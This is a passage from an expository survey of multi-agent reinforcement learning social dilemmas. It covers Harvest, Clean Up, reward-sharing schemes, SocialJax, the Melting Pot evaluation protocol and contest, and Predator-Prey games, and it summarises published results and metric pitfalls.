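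In Open, a single defector sharply reduced what all the others earned. Cooperators leave several apples in each patch so that it regrows quickly, but nothing stops a defector from eating them all, which destroys the patch for everybody. The defector then moves on to the next patch. The cooperators add to their own losses by continuing to hold back, which leaves the defector more to take.

Closed withstood one defector but suffered severely with two or more. A lone defector could still empty the room it was in, but to reach the other room it had to wander until the entrance came into view and then go through. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to this delay. With a second defector, both rooms are at risk. The explanation does not require any agent to stand guard, because the division into rooms confines the damage.

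On all three maps, the diagrams show fear without greed. An agent does worse by defecting when the others cooperate, because it destroys patches that would have kept feeding it. When enough others defect, the patches will not last anyway, so an agent does better by eating what it can. Cooperation would therefore be stable if every agent in a group held back, but agents that learn from individual reward start among others that are learning to pick as fast as possible.

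The diagrams probably overstate how fragile Open has to be, because the cooperators, as in the Gathering tests, had no practice against defectors. Agapiou and colleagues test agents in Open alongside unfamiliar overharvesters, and they regard tagging any overharvester that comes too close to a patch as part of the solution. Cooperators might learn to do this if they met a few defectors in training.

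## Clean Up: who maintains what everyone uses

In Clean Up, agents again earn a reward of 1 for each apple, but waste builds up in a river away from the orchard, and the more waste there is, the more slowly apples grow. An agent can remove nearby waste with a cleaning beam but earns no reward for doing so. Each episode starts with slightly too much waste for any apple to grow, so agents can't earn anything until at least one of them cleans the river. Hughes and colleagues introduced the game in 2018 with five agents, which could also fine one another under the same rules as in their Harvest game.

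Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, used a version with these growth rates:

| Share of the river covered by waste | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance per step that an apple appears at a given spot | 5% | 3.75% | 2.5% | 1.25% | 0 |

In the SocialJax version, one more river tile becomes polluted every two steps on average after the first 50 steps. To keep pollution constant, the group has to clean tiles at that rate, however many agents are picking apples. An extra harvester therefore doesn't increase the amount of cleaning needed, but it does compete for the apples.

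### Why the problem is greed

An agent that cleans gives up only the apples it could have picked in the meantime. While the river is too dirty for apples to grow, an agent that cleans alone is hardly worse off than one that does nothing, so the fear of being the only one to clean gives it little reason not to. Once other agents keep the river clean, an agent earns more by staying in the orchard, because it could be picking apples during every step it spends cleaning.

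Guo and colleagues measured a Schelling diagram for Clean Up in SocialJax and found a social dilemma. Apples grew only if at least three agents cooperated, and when enough co-players cooperated, a defector earned more than a cooperator. Hughes and colleagues had also found a social dilemma, using defectors with a disabled cleaning beam and cooperators that received a small group reward.

If two other agents are already cleaning, a third could gain by joining them, because its work would start the apples growing. This resembles the game of Chicken. But an agent that is rewarded only for its own apples has trouble discovering this benefit, because the reward comes only after a long sequence of unrewarded actions, and only if the others have left it an apple.

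Distance also favours specialisation. A cleaner that stays by the river and a harvester that stays among the trees waste no time walking between the two. For six agents, Radke and colleagues found that the best arrangement was two cleaners and four harvesters. This held when they halved the waste threshold or set the maximum growth rate of apples anywhere from 2.5 to 20 per cent. Under individual reward, however, the two cleaners have almost no reason to keep cleaning.

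### Penalties for being ahead or behind

Hughes and colleagues tried to solve the dilemma by changing what each agent learns from. They adapted a model from economics in which people dislike unequal outcomes:

uᵢ = rᵢ − [α ÷ (N − 1)] Σⱼ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − [β ÷ (N − 1)] Σⱼ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

Here rᵢ is the reward agent i has just received from the game, and uᵢ is the reward it learns from. The sums run over the other agents. Because agents seldom pick apples on the same step, the formula compares running totals, eᵢ, in which older rewards count for less and less. The α term penalises an agent for being behind the others, and the β term for being ahead. Hughes and colleagues describe the two terms as simplified models of envy and guilt.

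The best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Suppose one of five agents has a running total of 4 and the others have 0. The guilt term then subtracts 0.2 from the leader's reward on that step, and the envy term subtracts 5 from the reward of each of the others.

Giving all five agents the guilt term improved results in Clean Up: two of them consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group earned a high return. A harvester with this term loses reward while it is ahead, and the quickest way to close the gap is to clean, because cleaning produces apples for the others. The envy term brought no such improvement, because it gives agents a reason to fine those who are ahead, and fines don't make cleaning more attractive.

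In Harvest, the envy penalty worked much better than the guilt penalty and led a single agent to protect the orchard with fines. The fines reached overharvesters when and where they did the damage, whereas the guilt penalty rose and fell with the changing layout of the apples and gave only a small improvement. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the extra penalties, the benefits disappeared in both games, which suggests that the penalties work by giving an early signal of harm that would otherwise show up only much later.

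A simplified calculation in the same paper helps explain why guilt sustains cooperation only once several agents already cooperate. Suppose that, in the short term, a defector gains d and a cooperator gains a smaller amount c, and that x of the N players cooperate. A defector is then ahead of the group average by (d − c)x ÷ N. If guilt reduces its reward by b times that lead, cooperating becomes the better choice once bx ÷ N is greater than 1. With b = 2, more than half of the players must already be cooperating. Hughes and colleagues argue that early learning produces several cooperators in Clean Up but not in Harvest.

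Guilty agents were also easy to exploit, so most of the group had to have the guilt term. Each agent also had to see every other agent's running total of rewards, which a designer cannot always arrange.

### Social value orientation

A different approach gives agents a target for how rewards should be divided. Psychologists use the term social value orientation for a person's preference about how much goes to oneself and how much to others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, expressed it as an angle:

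θ = arctan(average reward of the others ÷ own reward)

If an agent and its co-players earn the same, the angle is 45°. If the others earn three times as much on average, it is about 72°. Each agent has a target angle and loses reward in proportion to the gap between the target and the actual angle. An agent with a target of 0° is selfish, and one with a target of 90° aims for the others to get all the reward.

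McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at random for each episode. In some populations all the agents had the same target, and in others the targets varied around an average. These are some of the Clean Up results, with equality measured on a scale where 1 means equal rewards:

| Targets | Average target | Group return | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0° | −10 | 0.16 |
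| Identical | 45° | 1 | 0.54 |
| Identical | 90° | 564 | 0.41 |
| Varied | 45° | 6 | 0.38 |
| Varied | 60° | 319 | 0.64 |
| Varied | 75° | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Among the identical altruists, most agents supported the others and a few took nearly all the apples. McKee and colleagues conclude that variety helps a population avoid this imbalance. In one of the successful varied populations, agents with higher targets cleaned more and tended to leave for the river while they could still see apples.

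The experiment does not fully separate the effect of variety from that of the average target, because no population had identical targets of 75°. Among the varied populations, the researchers found no significant benefit from a wider spread of targets in Clean Up when the average was high. But when Guo and colleagues gave all agents the same target in their version of the game, the return was 1,060 at 67.5° and 1,411 at 90°. A target somewhat below full altruism did not help those agents, so variety may still be part of the explanation.

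### SocialJax: nine games and six ways to train

SocialJax, the 2025 collection by Guo and colleagues, makes such comparisons much cheaper. It runs thousands of copies of a game at once on a graphics processor, and it trains agents in Clean Up 50 to 140 times faster than the Melting Pot version on the same machine. Three of its nine games are the Harvest maps, which showed fear without greed. The others are:

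| Game | Main rules | Main reason to defect |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | Apples grow only while the river is clean enough | greed |
| Coins | Any coin pays 1, but taking a coin of the other player's colour costs that player 2 | fear |
| Coop Mining | Iron pays 1 to a lone miner; gold pays 8 each to two to four agents that mine it together | greed |
| Mushrooms | Red pays 1 to the eater; green pays 2, split among all; blue pays 3, split among everyone but the eater; orange costs everyone 0.2 | fear |
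| Gift Refinement | Tokens triple in number when an agent gives them away, up to twice | fear |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | Agents collect "cooperate" and "defect" tokens, and their mixtures set the payoffs when two agents meet | greed |

Guo and colleagues compared six training methods. Three use the same learning rule, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which improves a policy in small steps. They differ only in whether the reward is individual, common or partly exchanged. The fourth, MAPPO, also judges actions during training with a network that receives all the agents' observations. The fifth, value decomposition networks (VDN), treats the team's expected reward as a sum of separate estimates, one for each agent. The sixth is social value orientation.

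Under reward exchange, each of the n agents keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others:

Uᵢ = s rᵢ + [(1 − s) ÷ (n − 1)] Σⱼ rⱼ, where the sum runs over the other agents.

The results use a sharing ratio instead of s. This ratio is what an agent gains when a co-player picks an apple, divided by what it gains from picking one itself. It is 0 under individual reward and 1 under common reward. For seven agents, a ratio of 0.5 means s = 1/4, so an agent keeps a quarter of each apple it picks and each of the other six receives an eighth. An agent then gains from cleaning roughly when this gives the others more than twice as many apples as it could have picked in the same time.

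| Game | Individual reward | Ratio 0.25 | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 0.75 | Common reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Harvest: Closed | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| Harvest: Partnership | 69 | 136 | 292 | 328 | 342 |
| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Mushrooms | 232 | 342 | 415 | 410 | 398 |
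| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | 144 | 233 | 260 | 226 | 227 |

Some reward sharing improved the return in every game, but the amount needed differed. In Coop Mining, a ratio of 0.25 gave nearly all the benefit. In Gift Refinement, anything less than fully shared reward lowered the return. Clean Up is the clearest case in which agents did better with partly than with fully shared reward. Results at the middle ratios varied a lot between runs (the standard deviation was 340 at 0.5 and 410 at 0.75), so the exact best ratio is uncertain, but the gap between 1,780 and 970 is still large.

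Returns alone do not show how agents behaved, so each game also has its own measure of cooperation. In Harvest, this is the number of apples left on the map. Agents with a 90° target left more apples than agents with common reward on all three maps, but they harvested less. In Open, they left about 38 apples instead of 24, and their return was 255 instead of 420. Guo and colleagues explain that altruistic agents may avoid apples so that others can have them, and in extreme cases nobody picks any. The cooperation measure is then high even though the group is wasting most of what it could safely eat.

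### Credit assignment and lazy agents

Surprisingly, common reward produced little more than half the best return in Clean Up, even though it removes every conflict of interest. Guo and colleagues point to two difficulties with learning from a shared reward.

A common reward makes credit assignment difficult. With seven agents, each agent's contribution is mixed with those of six others, and the effect of cleaning is delayed. Partial sharing makes an agent's own apples count for more than other agents' apples, so the agent gets a clearer signal about harvesting and is still rewarded for useful cleaning.

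The other is the lazy agent problem, in which an agent contributes little because its teammates' work keeps its reward high. Unlike a free rider, a lazy agent under common reward would earn more if it worked, because the whole team would. It stays lazy because it has not learned that its effort raises the reward.

In SocialJax, which counts cleaned river tiles, agents scored 110 under common reward, 107 at the best sharing ratio and 9 under individual reward. Common reward therefore produced enough cleaning, but agents collected far fewer apples than at the best sharing ratio. Too few of them may have been harvesting well.

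*Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (Radke, Larson and colleagues, 2023) examines the benefit and the drawback of sharing rewards in a model where each teammate receives the team's average reward. In a larger team, it is more likely that someone is collecting a reward when an agent does useful work that earns nothing by itself, so the agent gets some reward for that work straight away. But in a team of n agents, one agent's apple raises the average by only 1/n. As the team grows, its average reward settles towards a steady value whatever any one agent does, which leaves the agent less to learn from.

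One experiment used a small artificial world with four locations. An agent had to visit one location to switch on a reward that it or a teammate could collect at another. A lone agent achieved 25 per cent of the best possible return, and a team of two achieved 67 per cent. Larger teams learned less about which actions mattered and visited the switch too often. In Clean Up, teams of two and four did best, with half the agents cleaning and half harvesting. In the team of four, the two cleaners worked on different parts of the river. In the team of six, three agents cleaned, but two of them largely worked on the same stretch, so the extra cleaner hardly increased the supply of apples.

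### How teams change the number of cleaners

In their 2022 experiments, Radke and colleagues always used six agents, trained with PPO, and varied only how the agents shared rewards. Each agent received the average reward of its team. The table shows the most common division of labour in eight runs, except for agents without teams, where it describes the run that the researchers chose as typical.

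| Team structure | Mainly cleaning | Mainly harvesting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team of six | 4 | 2 | high return, but below both smaller-team structures |
| Two teams of three | 2 | 4 | highest returns, high equality |
| Three teams of two | 2 | 4 | highest returns, somewhat less equal |
| No teams | 1 | 5 | few apples and low returns |

With one team of six, a cleaner receives a sixth of every apple, which is enough to keep it at the river even when another harvester would be more useful. In two of the eight runs, the team split into three cleaners and three harvesters, which was still not the best arrangement. Smaller teams weaken this incentive to stay at the river, because a team that sends all its members there has nobody picking apples for it.

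The three pairs reached the best division of work, two cleaners and four harvesters, but less fairly. Two pairs each supplied one cleaner and one harvester, while both members of the third harvested and relied on the other pairs' cleaning. The group return was high partly because the third pair was free riding, so a total of two cleaners does not show whether everyone contributes fairly.

In *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) made each agent's reward a weighted sum of its own earnings, its team's average and the average of all six agents. When only the six-agent average counted, the agents again usually split into four cleaners and two harvesters, with a mean return of 230. When each agent's own earnings had a weight of 0.2 and the six-agent average had 0.8, the split changed to two cleaners and four harvesters, and the mean return rose by a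 third to 306.

With these weights, an agent gains 0.2 + 0.8/6, or about 0.33, from an apple it picks itself, and 0.8/6, or about 0.13, from one that another agent picks. The ratio of the second gain to the first is 0.4, close to the sharing ratio of 0.5 that worked best in SocialJax. The two studies used different versions of the game and different numbers of agents, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that partial sharing helps in Clean Up. The shift from four cleaners to two also supports the idea that common reward left too few agents harvesting.

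### Learning how much to share

In these experiments, the researchers chose the sharing rule. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations*, had the agents learn it. In their method, called RESVO, each agent has a second network that decides what fraction of its reward to keep and what fraction to give to each of the others, depending on what it sees and what they do. If wᵢⱼ is the fraction that agent i passes to agent j, then agent j learns from

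wⱼⱼrⱼ + Σ wᵢⱼrᵢ, where the sum runs over the other agents i.

The sharing network is trained to increase the agent's own reward from the game, taking into account how sharing reward changes the behaviour of others. A harvester can therefore learn to share reward with a cleaner because the cleaning brings the harvester more apples. Each fraction lies between 0 and 1, but an agent's fractions do not have to add up to 1, so the total reward used for learning can exceed the total from the game. Li and colleagues judge the agents by their reward from the game, so this extra reward does not count as success.

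RESVO treats the set of fractions an agent receives as its role and gives that role to the agent's policy as an input. Agents that receive similar fractions should come to do similar work. RESVO also limits how many independent patterns the fractions can form. A limit of two worked best in Clean Up, which matches the split between cleaners and harvesters. Training also rewards roles that an observer could identify from an agent's behaviour over time, which discourages agents from switching back and forth.

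In a two-agent game on a 10 × 10 map, RESVO produced one steady cleaner and one harvester that shared its reward with the cleaner. LIO, an earlier method in which agents learn to give each other incentives, also divided the work, but the cleaner's effort varied much more. Agents trained with two other sharing methods, LToS and D3C, hardly cleaned. With ten agents on a 48 × 18 map, RESVO earned about twice as much as LIO. LToS and D3C improved when Li and colleagues added RESVO's role mechanism to them. This is better evidence for the mechanism than the comparison with LIO, because RESVO and LIO differ in several ways.

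RESVO's agents learn their roles, but the designer still has to make a good guess at how many roles to allow. Limits of three or four roles also worked well, but with a limit of one, all the agents learned similar roles, and with nine, their roles became nearly random. Li and colleagues note that fixed roles can be unfair, and that agents able to change roles may do better where the work changes.

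### Whether permanent cleaners are a success

Researchers disagree about how to judge an agent that only cleans. McKee and colleagues regard extreme specialisation as a failure of training, because such agents keep doing the same work however the group around them changes. Radke and colleagues regard it as a useful role that agents have found for themselves. The disagreement is partly explained by differences between their experiments. Radke and colleagues trained the same six agents together throughout, so each could rely on the others to do their part. McKee and colleagues drew five agents at random from a population of 30, so a group could contain too many cleaners or none.

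Specialisation is not always most productive, even in a fixed group. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) describes a difficult two-agent version in which the agents had limited capacity for work. Most pairs trained with a standard method split into one cleaner and one harvester, which took almost all the apples. Agents with an added preference for altruism and fairness learned more slowly, but they shared the cleaning and collected significantly more apples. If one agent cannot do all the necessary cleaning, a strict division of labour leaves the river too dirty for enough apples to grow.

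Clean Up remains a common test of such preferences, for example in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026), which combines altruism with a fairness objective. Agents that are not trained from scratch may also leave the river to others. In OpenCleanup, a later variant, Guo and colleagues saw language-model agents drift towards this kind of free riding. When agents are trained in a fixed group, a high return does not show whether they can notice that nobody is cleaning and take over the job.

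## Melting Pot: testing agents with partners they have never met

Agents that train together for millions of steps adapt to one another's habits. In Clean Up, a harvester may learn that the same two agents always clean the river, and a cleaner may learn that nobody else will. Both can collect high rewards in training but do badly when an unfamiliar agent joins the group. Researchers in other areas of machine learning check for this kind of overfitting by testing programs on examples not used in training.

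Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues applied the same idea to groups of agents in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021). Their example is a company that makes self-driving cars and does not know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority. The cars have to drive well among strangers, and traffic also has to keep moving if every car behaves the same way. Building a new game world for every test would take a lot of work, but changing an agent's partners also changes its task, so the researchers kept the worlds and changed the partners. The first version of Melting Pot had over 80 tests, and the 2022 version has more than 250 across more than 50 games.

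### The protocol

The substrate is a game's map, objects and rules. The focal population consists of the agents under test, and the background population consists of bots that those agents have never met. A scenario combines a substrate with a background population and fixes how many players come from each population. Researchers can train their agents in the substrate by any method and for as long as they like, but they cannot train them in the scenarios. The agents do not learn during the test.

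In resident mode, focal agents outnumber the bots, and the test is usually whether the focal agents keep cooperating when a few strangers are present. In visitor mode, the bots are the majority, and the focal agents often have to learn a convention that the bots already follow. The 2021 version also had a universalisation mode, in which copies of one focal policy control every player. A policy that leaves cleaning the river to others fails badly in this mode because no player cleans it.

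The main score is the focal per-capita return:

R̄ = (c₁R₁ + … + c_N R_N) ÷ m

Here Rᵢ is the expected return of player i, m is the number of focal players, and cᵢ is 1 for a focal player and 0 for a bot, so the bots' returns do not count. Agapiou and colleagues explain that the total return of all players would not work across the whole suite, because in a purely competitive game it is always zero. They suggest the bots' return as a secondary measure of whether the focal agents harm others.

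To make a bot, the designers first choose the behaviour they want. If a single reward function can produce it, they train the bot on that. Otherwise they train a network to pursue several goals on command and write a short script that switches between them. One of the scripted Clean Up bots cleans only while other players are cleaning.

### One scenario from training to score

In one Clean Up scenario, a bot joins six focal agents. It starts cleaning the river when at least two other players are cleaning, and stops if the others leave it to clean alone.

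Agapiou and colleagues first trained seven agents together in ordinary Clean Up, each for a billion steps, with no bots present. For each test episode, they filled the six focal places by drawing at random from those seven agents, and the same agent could fill several places. If the six focal players earn 100, 100, 100, 100, 40 and 40 apples in an episode and the bot earns 30, the focal per-capita return is 480 ÷ 6 = 80, because the bot's apples are not counted.

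The random draws can disrupt a division of labour learned in training. Suppose training has produced two permanent cleaners and five permanent harvesters, which might work well for the original seven. In about 13 per cent of test episodes, the six draws include no cleaner. In about 45 per cent, they include fewer than two, so the bot does not help. Leibo and colleagues designed the protocol this way because they wanted generalists that take up a role in response to what others are doing, which is close to McKee and colleagues' view of permanent cleaners.

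Other Clean Up scenarios call for different behaviour:

| What the bots do | Focal agents | Bots | What earns the focal agents most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean a lot, whatever others do | 3 | 4 | Only harvesting |
| Never clean | 4 | 3 | Cleaning together, so that apples grow faster than the bots can eat them |
| Clean for 200 steps, then eat for 200 | 3 | 4 | Cleaning while the bots eat |
| Clean if at least two others do | 6 | 1 | Keeping at least two cleaners at the river |
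| Clean if at least three others do | 2 | 5 | Helping to start the cleaning, then only harvesting |

An agent with one fixed habit can't do well in all of these scenarios. But a high score doesn't always mean that an agent is generous. Among bots that always clean and seldom eat, harvesting is best for everybody, because the apples would otherwise go to waste. In the last scenario, the focal agents do best by getting the bots to work and then free riding on them.

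### The 2022 baselines

Agapiou and colleagues trained agents with ACB and V-MPO, two general reinforcement learning methods, and with OPRE, which was designed for several interacting agents. They also trained prosocial versions on a common reward. They did not tune the algorithms carefully, and they present the results as a rough guide to what standard methods could do at the time.

ACB did best on average, followed by V-MPO and then OPRE. In the 2021 tests, an earlier version of ACB had come last of the three. The researchers mainly attribute its improvement to PopArt, a component that keeps learning stable when rewards differ greatly in size. V-MPO had used PopArt from the beginning, but ACB gained it only in 2022. If they are right, the ranking partly reflected how well each algorithm handled rewards of different sizes, which has little to do with social skill.

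Prosocial agents did worse on average than self-interested ones. Agapiou and colleagues point to the credit-assignment and lazy-agent problems that also affected common reward in SocialJax. Yet in Clean Up, only the prosocial agents did significantly better than random play. They also did better than self-interested agents in versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, and in the Open and Partnership orchards. The researchers concluded that to do well throughout the suite, an agent would have to balance its own interest against the group's according to circumstances.

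In some games, none of the algorithms did much better than random play. These included Collaborative Cooking, where agents prepare dishes together, and Running with Scissors, which is based on rock-paper-scissors.

### How the scores can mislead

Returns in different games are not comparable, so Agapiou and colleagues converted them to a common scale:

score = (R̄ − lowest return) ÷ (highest return − lowest return)

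The lowest return usually comes from an agent that acts at random. The highest usually comes from an "exploiter", a self-interested agent that trains for a billion steps on the test scenario itself. If random agents average 0 and exploiters average 160 in a scenario with one bot, a return of 80 becomes a score of 0.5.

The scale is misleading when random play scores very badly. Suppose random play earns −100, the exploiter earns 10, and an agent that has not learned to cooperate earns 0. That agent's score is 100 ÷ 110, or 0.91, which is close to the exploiter's score of 1. Only 0.09 of the scale is left to show any further learning.

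Agapiou and colleagues found this kind of error in Coins. A player loses 2 points whenever its partner takes a coin of the player's colour, so an agent that wanders about while its partner collects everything can end up far below zero. The trained agents got high scores, but the researchers watched them play and found that none had learned to cooperate.

The top of the scale can fail as well. In 11 scenarios, the exploiter did no better than random play:

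| Game | Scenarios where the exploiter failed |
|---|---|
| Collaborative Cooking (four kitchens) | 4 |
| Paintball: King of the Hill | 3 |
| Clean Up | 1 |
| Commons Harvest: Closed | 1 |
| Predator Prey: Random Forest | 1 |
| Territory: Inside Out | 1 |

In five other scenarios, all in Running with Scissors, an ACB exploiter failed but an OPRE exploiter did well. The Clean Up case is the scenario with three bots that never clean. Its four self-interested exploiters face the same dilemma as any other selfish agents, so training on the test scenario does not necessarily teach them to clean.

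When the exploiter fails, the other agents' scores come out too high. If random agents and exploiters earn 0 and the best tested agent earns 2, that agent gets the maximum score of 1, even if a group that cleaned together could have earned 100. In one set of Collaborative Cooking tests, the random agent beat every trained agent because it stayed out of the way of the competent bots. An average score over many scenarios is therefore hard to interpret without the raw returns.

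### The 2023 contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes the design and results of the Melting Pot contest, which attracted more than 600 participants in over 100 teams. The organisers wanted to promote "cooperative intelligence", which they defined as an agent's ability, with many kinds of partners, to achieve its goals in ways that also benefit others. But they ranked teams by focal per-capita return.

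Teams had to submit agents for four substrates:

- Clean Up, with 7 players.
- Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena, with 8 players.
- Allelopathic Harvest, with 16 players, who do best if they agree on one crop.
- Territory: Rooms, with 9 players, who claim walls and can break into one another's rooms.

During development, 73 teams tested their agents on 22 public scenarios. The final ranking covered 23 teams and used 51 hidden scenarios. Most entries played 80 episodes of each hidden scenario. The organisers scaled the scores so that 1 matched the best of the 2022 baselines. Eight of the 23 teams scored above 1.

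The winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote its agents' rules by hand. In Clean Up, its agents first lined up at the west wall. At step 35, the two nearest the water became cleaners and the others at the wall became harvesters. A cleaner switched to harvesting if it had seen no dirt for 20 steps or if enough other players were in the water. In Territory, agents began with a fixed routine of turning and firing, and treated as an outsider any neighbour that did not follow the same routine. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they preferred to collect "defect" tokens.

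Another high-ranking team also wrote rules, including one that lined agents up by the river in a similar way. Other strong entries used reinforcement learning. One rewarded cleaners whenever somebody ate an apple, based on how much each had cleaned in the previous ten steps. Another gave every agent the group's average reward in Clean Up, plus a small bonus for cleaning.

Trivedi and colleagues found that teams whose focal agents earned high returns often left the bots with low returns, especially if the team used hand-written rules. In one Territory episode, two focal agents eliminated the only bot and then divided the space between themselves. In a Clean Up scenario, focal agents recognised each other by lining up, cleaned just enough to get a bot working, and then left to eat apples.

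The ranking favoured such behaviour because it used only the focal agents' per-capita return. Suppose two focal agents and a bot would each earn 30 if they lived side by side. If the focal agents remove the bot and earn 40 each, their per-capita return rises from 30 to 40, while the total for all three players falls from 90 to 80.

The organisers had assumed that learning agents would not exploit the difference between focal agents and bots, and had not considered hand-written agents. They concluded that a future contest should also measure the other players' welfare and use more varied scenarios. They also proposed ranking teams on each substrate separately, because the top two had done very well on a few substrates and very badly on others. Despite these problems, eight teams beat the baselines with partners they had not trained with, several of them using learned policies. This shows progress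 in adapting to unfamiliar partners, but is much weaker evidence of progress in cooperating with them.

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reanalysed the contest data to estimate which social abilities each entry had. The organisers had labelled every scenario with the demands it makes, such as reciprocity or following a convention, and the reanalysis used seven of these. For each entry, they estimated a probability θ of coping with each demand when it is present, and a single "base chance" ρ that applies to any demand that is absent. The expected score in a scenario is the product of the seven probabilities that apply. If ρ is 0.95, an entry should score about 0.70 (0.95⁷) in a scenario with none of the demands. If the scenario demands only reciprocity and the entry's θ for it is 0.5, the expected score falls to about 0.37.

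Higher-scoring entries had higher base chances, so they did particularly well where none of these abilities was needed. Some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and at following conventions. Tešić and colleagues suggest that the leading teams may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios where cooperation brought no extra reward. They acknowledge that general competence at the games would produce the same pattern. The estimates are rough, because some demands occur in only a few scenarios and others always occur together.

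### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers that report Melting Pot results do not all follow the protocol. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation*, did test a learning agent with unfamiliar partners. Their method, MRDG, keeps a memory of how other agents behaved in earlier situations. It looks up the most similar cases and uses them to adjust part of the agent's own network during play. The researchers trained for 500 million frames and used one test scenario for each of six substrates. These are the mean returns on three of them, compared with three earlier methods for adapting to new partners:

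| Method | Clean Up | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRDG | 233 | 12.3 | 14.6 |
| RPM | 152 | 9.8 | 13.7 |
| CSP | 87 | 6.1 | 2.6 |
| ODITS | 18 | 5.6 | 2.4 |

MRDG and RPM both train with a varied store of past policies. When Wang and colleagues removed that store from MRDG, its Stag Hunt return fell from 14.6 to 7.9, which supports the idea that training with varied partners helps agents deal with new ones. The paper says in one place that training used all six substrates and in another that it left out the test substrate, so it is unclear whether the agent also had to cope with an unfamiliar game. The results can't be ranked against the contest entries because they cover only one scenario per substrate and the scores aren't normalised.

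*Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning* (Zhang, Imani and colleagues, 2026) reports scores that look much higher. When several agents learn at once, one agent's improvement can undo another's, and their policies may cycle. The method, HPML, keeps only the part of the agents' combined update that could come from pursuing a single common objective. Its two versions averaged 98.7 and 98.2 per cent of a normalised return over ten substrates, while the best standard method averaged 79.4 per cent.

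These appear to be training returns, since the paper describes no background population. The percentages also do not show how close the agents came to the best possible result. In every substrate at least one method scored exactly 100, and one method scored 0 throughout, so the scale seems to run from the worst to the best of the methods compared. In Clean Up, the better version scored 100 and MAPPO, the method it builds on, scored 86, but this lead is unreliable because the better version's score had a standard error of 26. Training lasted 10 million steps, a hundredth as long as the 2022 runs.

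Some researchers use the substrates for tests that involve no unfamiliar partners. *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026), for example, trained one network to play ten different characters and measured whether the characters were distinct enough to identify from their behaviour. In Clean Up, the correct character was the best match 69 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent by chance.

The protocol has also been applied to agents built on language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) keeps the separation between substrate and background population, along with the resident and visitor modes, but uses them in Concordia, the software the contest organisers had chosen for their next competition.

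## Predator-Prey: defending against a common threat

In early pursuit games such as Wolfpack, it was usually the hunters that had to cooperate. *MAgent* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2017) presented software that can run grid worlds with up to a million agents. In one of its example games, pursuit, predators earn reward by attacking prey, and prey lose reward when attacked. Trained predators learned to join their neighbours in surrounding a prey, and could then attack it on every step. *MAgent* describes no cooperation among the prey. In Melting Pot's four predator-prey games, by contrast, prey can protect one another by staying close together.

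### How prey stay alive

Each game has 13 players, each assigned the role of predator or prey. Prey eat apples and acorns. An apple is worth 1, and a prey eats it at once. An acorn is worth 18 but takes a long time to eat, and the prey cannot move until it has finished. According to meltingpot-pz's *Predator Prey*, the documentation of a reimplementation, prey can carry an acorn elsewhere before eating it, and must be fully rested to start. Predators earn reward by eating prey. They can also eat one another, which earns no reward but removes a competitor. Eaten players return 200 steps later.

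Agapiou and colleagues describe two ways prey are protected. The first is tall grass, which predators cannot enter, although a predator at the edge can still reach one cell in. The second is staying near other prey. When a predator tries to eat a prey, the game counts the other prey and the predators within a radius of 3, excluding any prey that is eating an acorn. If the prey outnumber the predators, the attack fails. In the reimplementation, the attack succeeds if the numbers are equal, and exhausted players are not counted on either side.

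Players can move at top speed for only a limited number of steps, then slow down until they have rested by standing still. Predators are faster than prey but tire sooner. A coloured bar above each player shows everyone how tired it is.

Suppose three prey stand together near one predator. Each has two companions, so the predator cannot eat any of them. If one prey starts eating an acorn, it no longer counts as a companion to the other two. Each of them then has only one companion against one predator, and the predator can eat either of them because a tie does not protect them. The prey with the acorn is still protected by the other two but does not protect them. This example follows Agapiou and colleagues in counting only the other prey. If the count also includes the prey under attack, the group stays safe while one member eats but not while two do.

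Prey can move, turn, stand still and eat, but they cannot fight, so they defend one another only by being nearby, rested and not busy with an acorn.

### When an acorn is worth the risk

Suppose a prey can safely pick *a* apples per step, and that an acorn would occupy it for *k* steps, including the time to fetch it. Let *p* be the probability that a predator catches the prey before it finishes. Assume that an unfinished acorn earns nothing, that any capture comes at the end of the *k* steps, and that the only other cost of capture is 200 steps without apples. The acorn is then the better choice if

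18(1 − p) − 200ap > ak, which means p < (18 − ak) ÷ (18 + 200a)

The table shows the highest risk worth taking for two illustrative values of *k*.

| Apples available | Acorn takes 30 steps | Acorn takes 60 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One every 50 steps | 79% | 76% |
| One every 20 steps | 59% | 54% |
| One every 10 steps | 39% | 32% |
| One every 5 steps | 21% | 10% |

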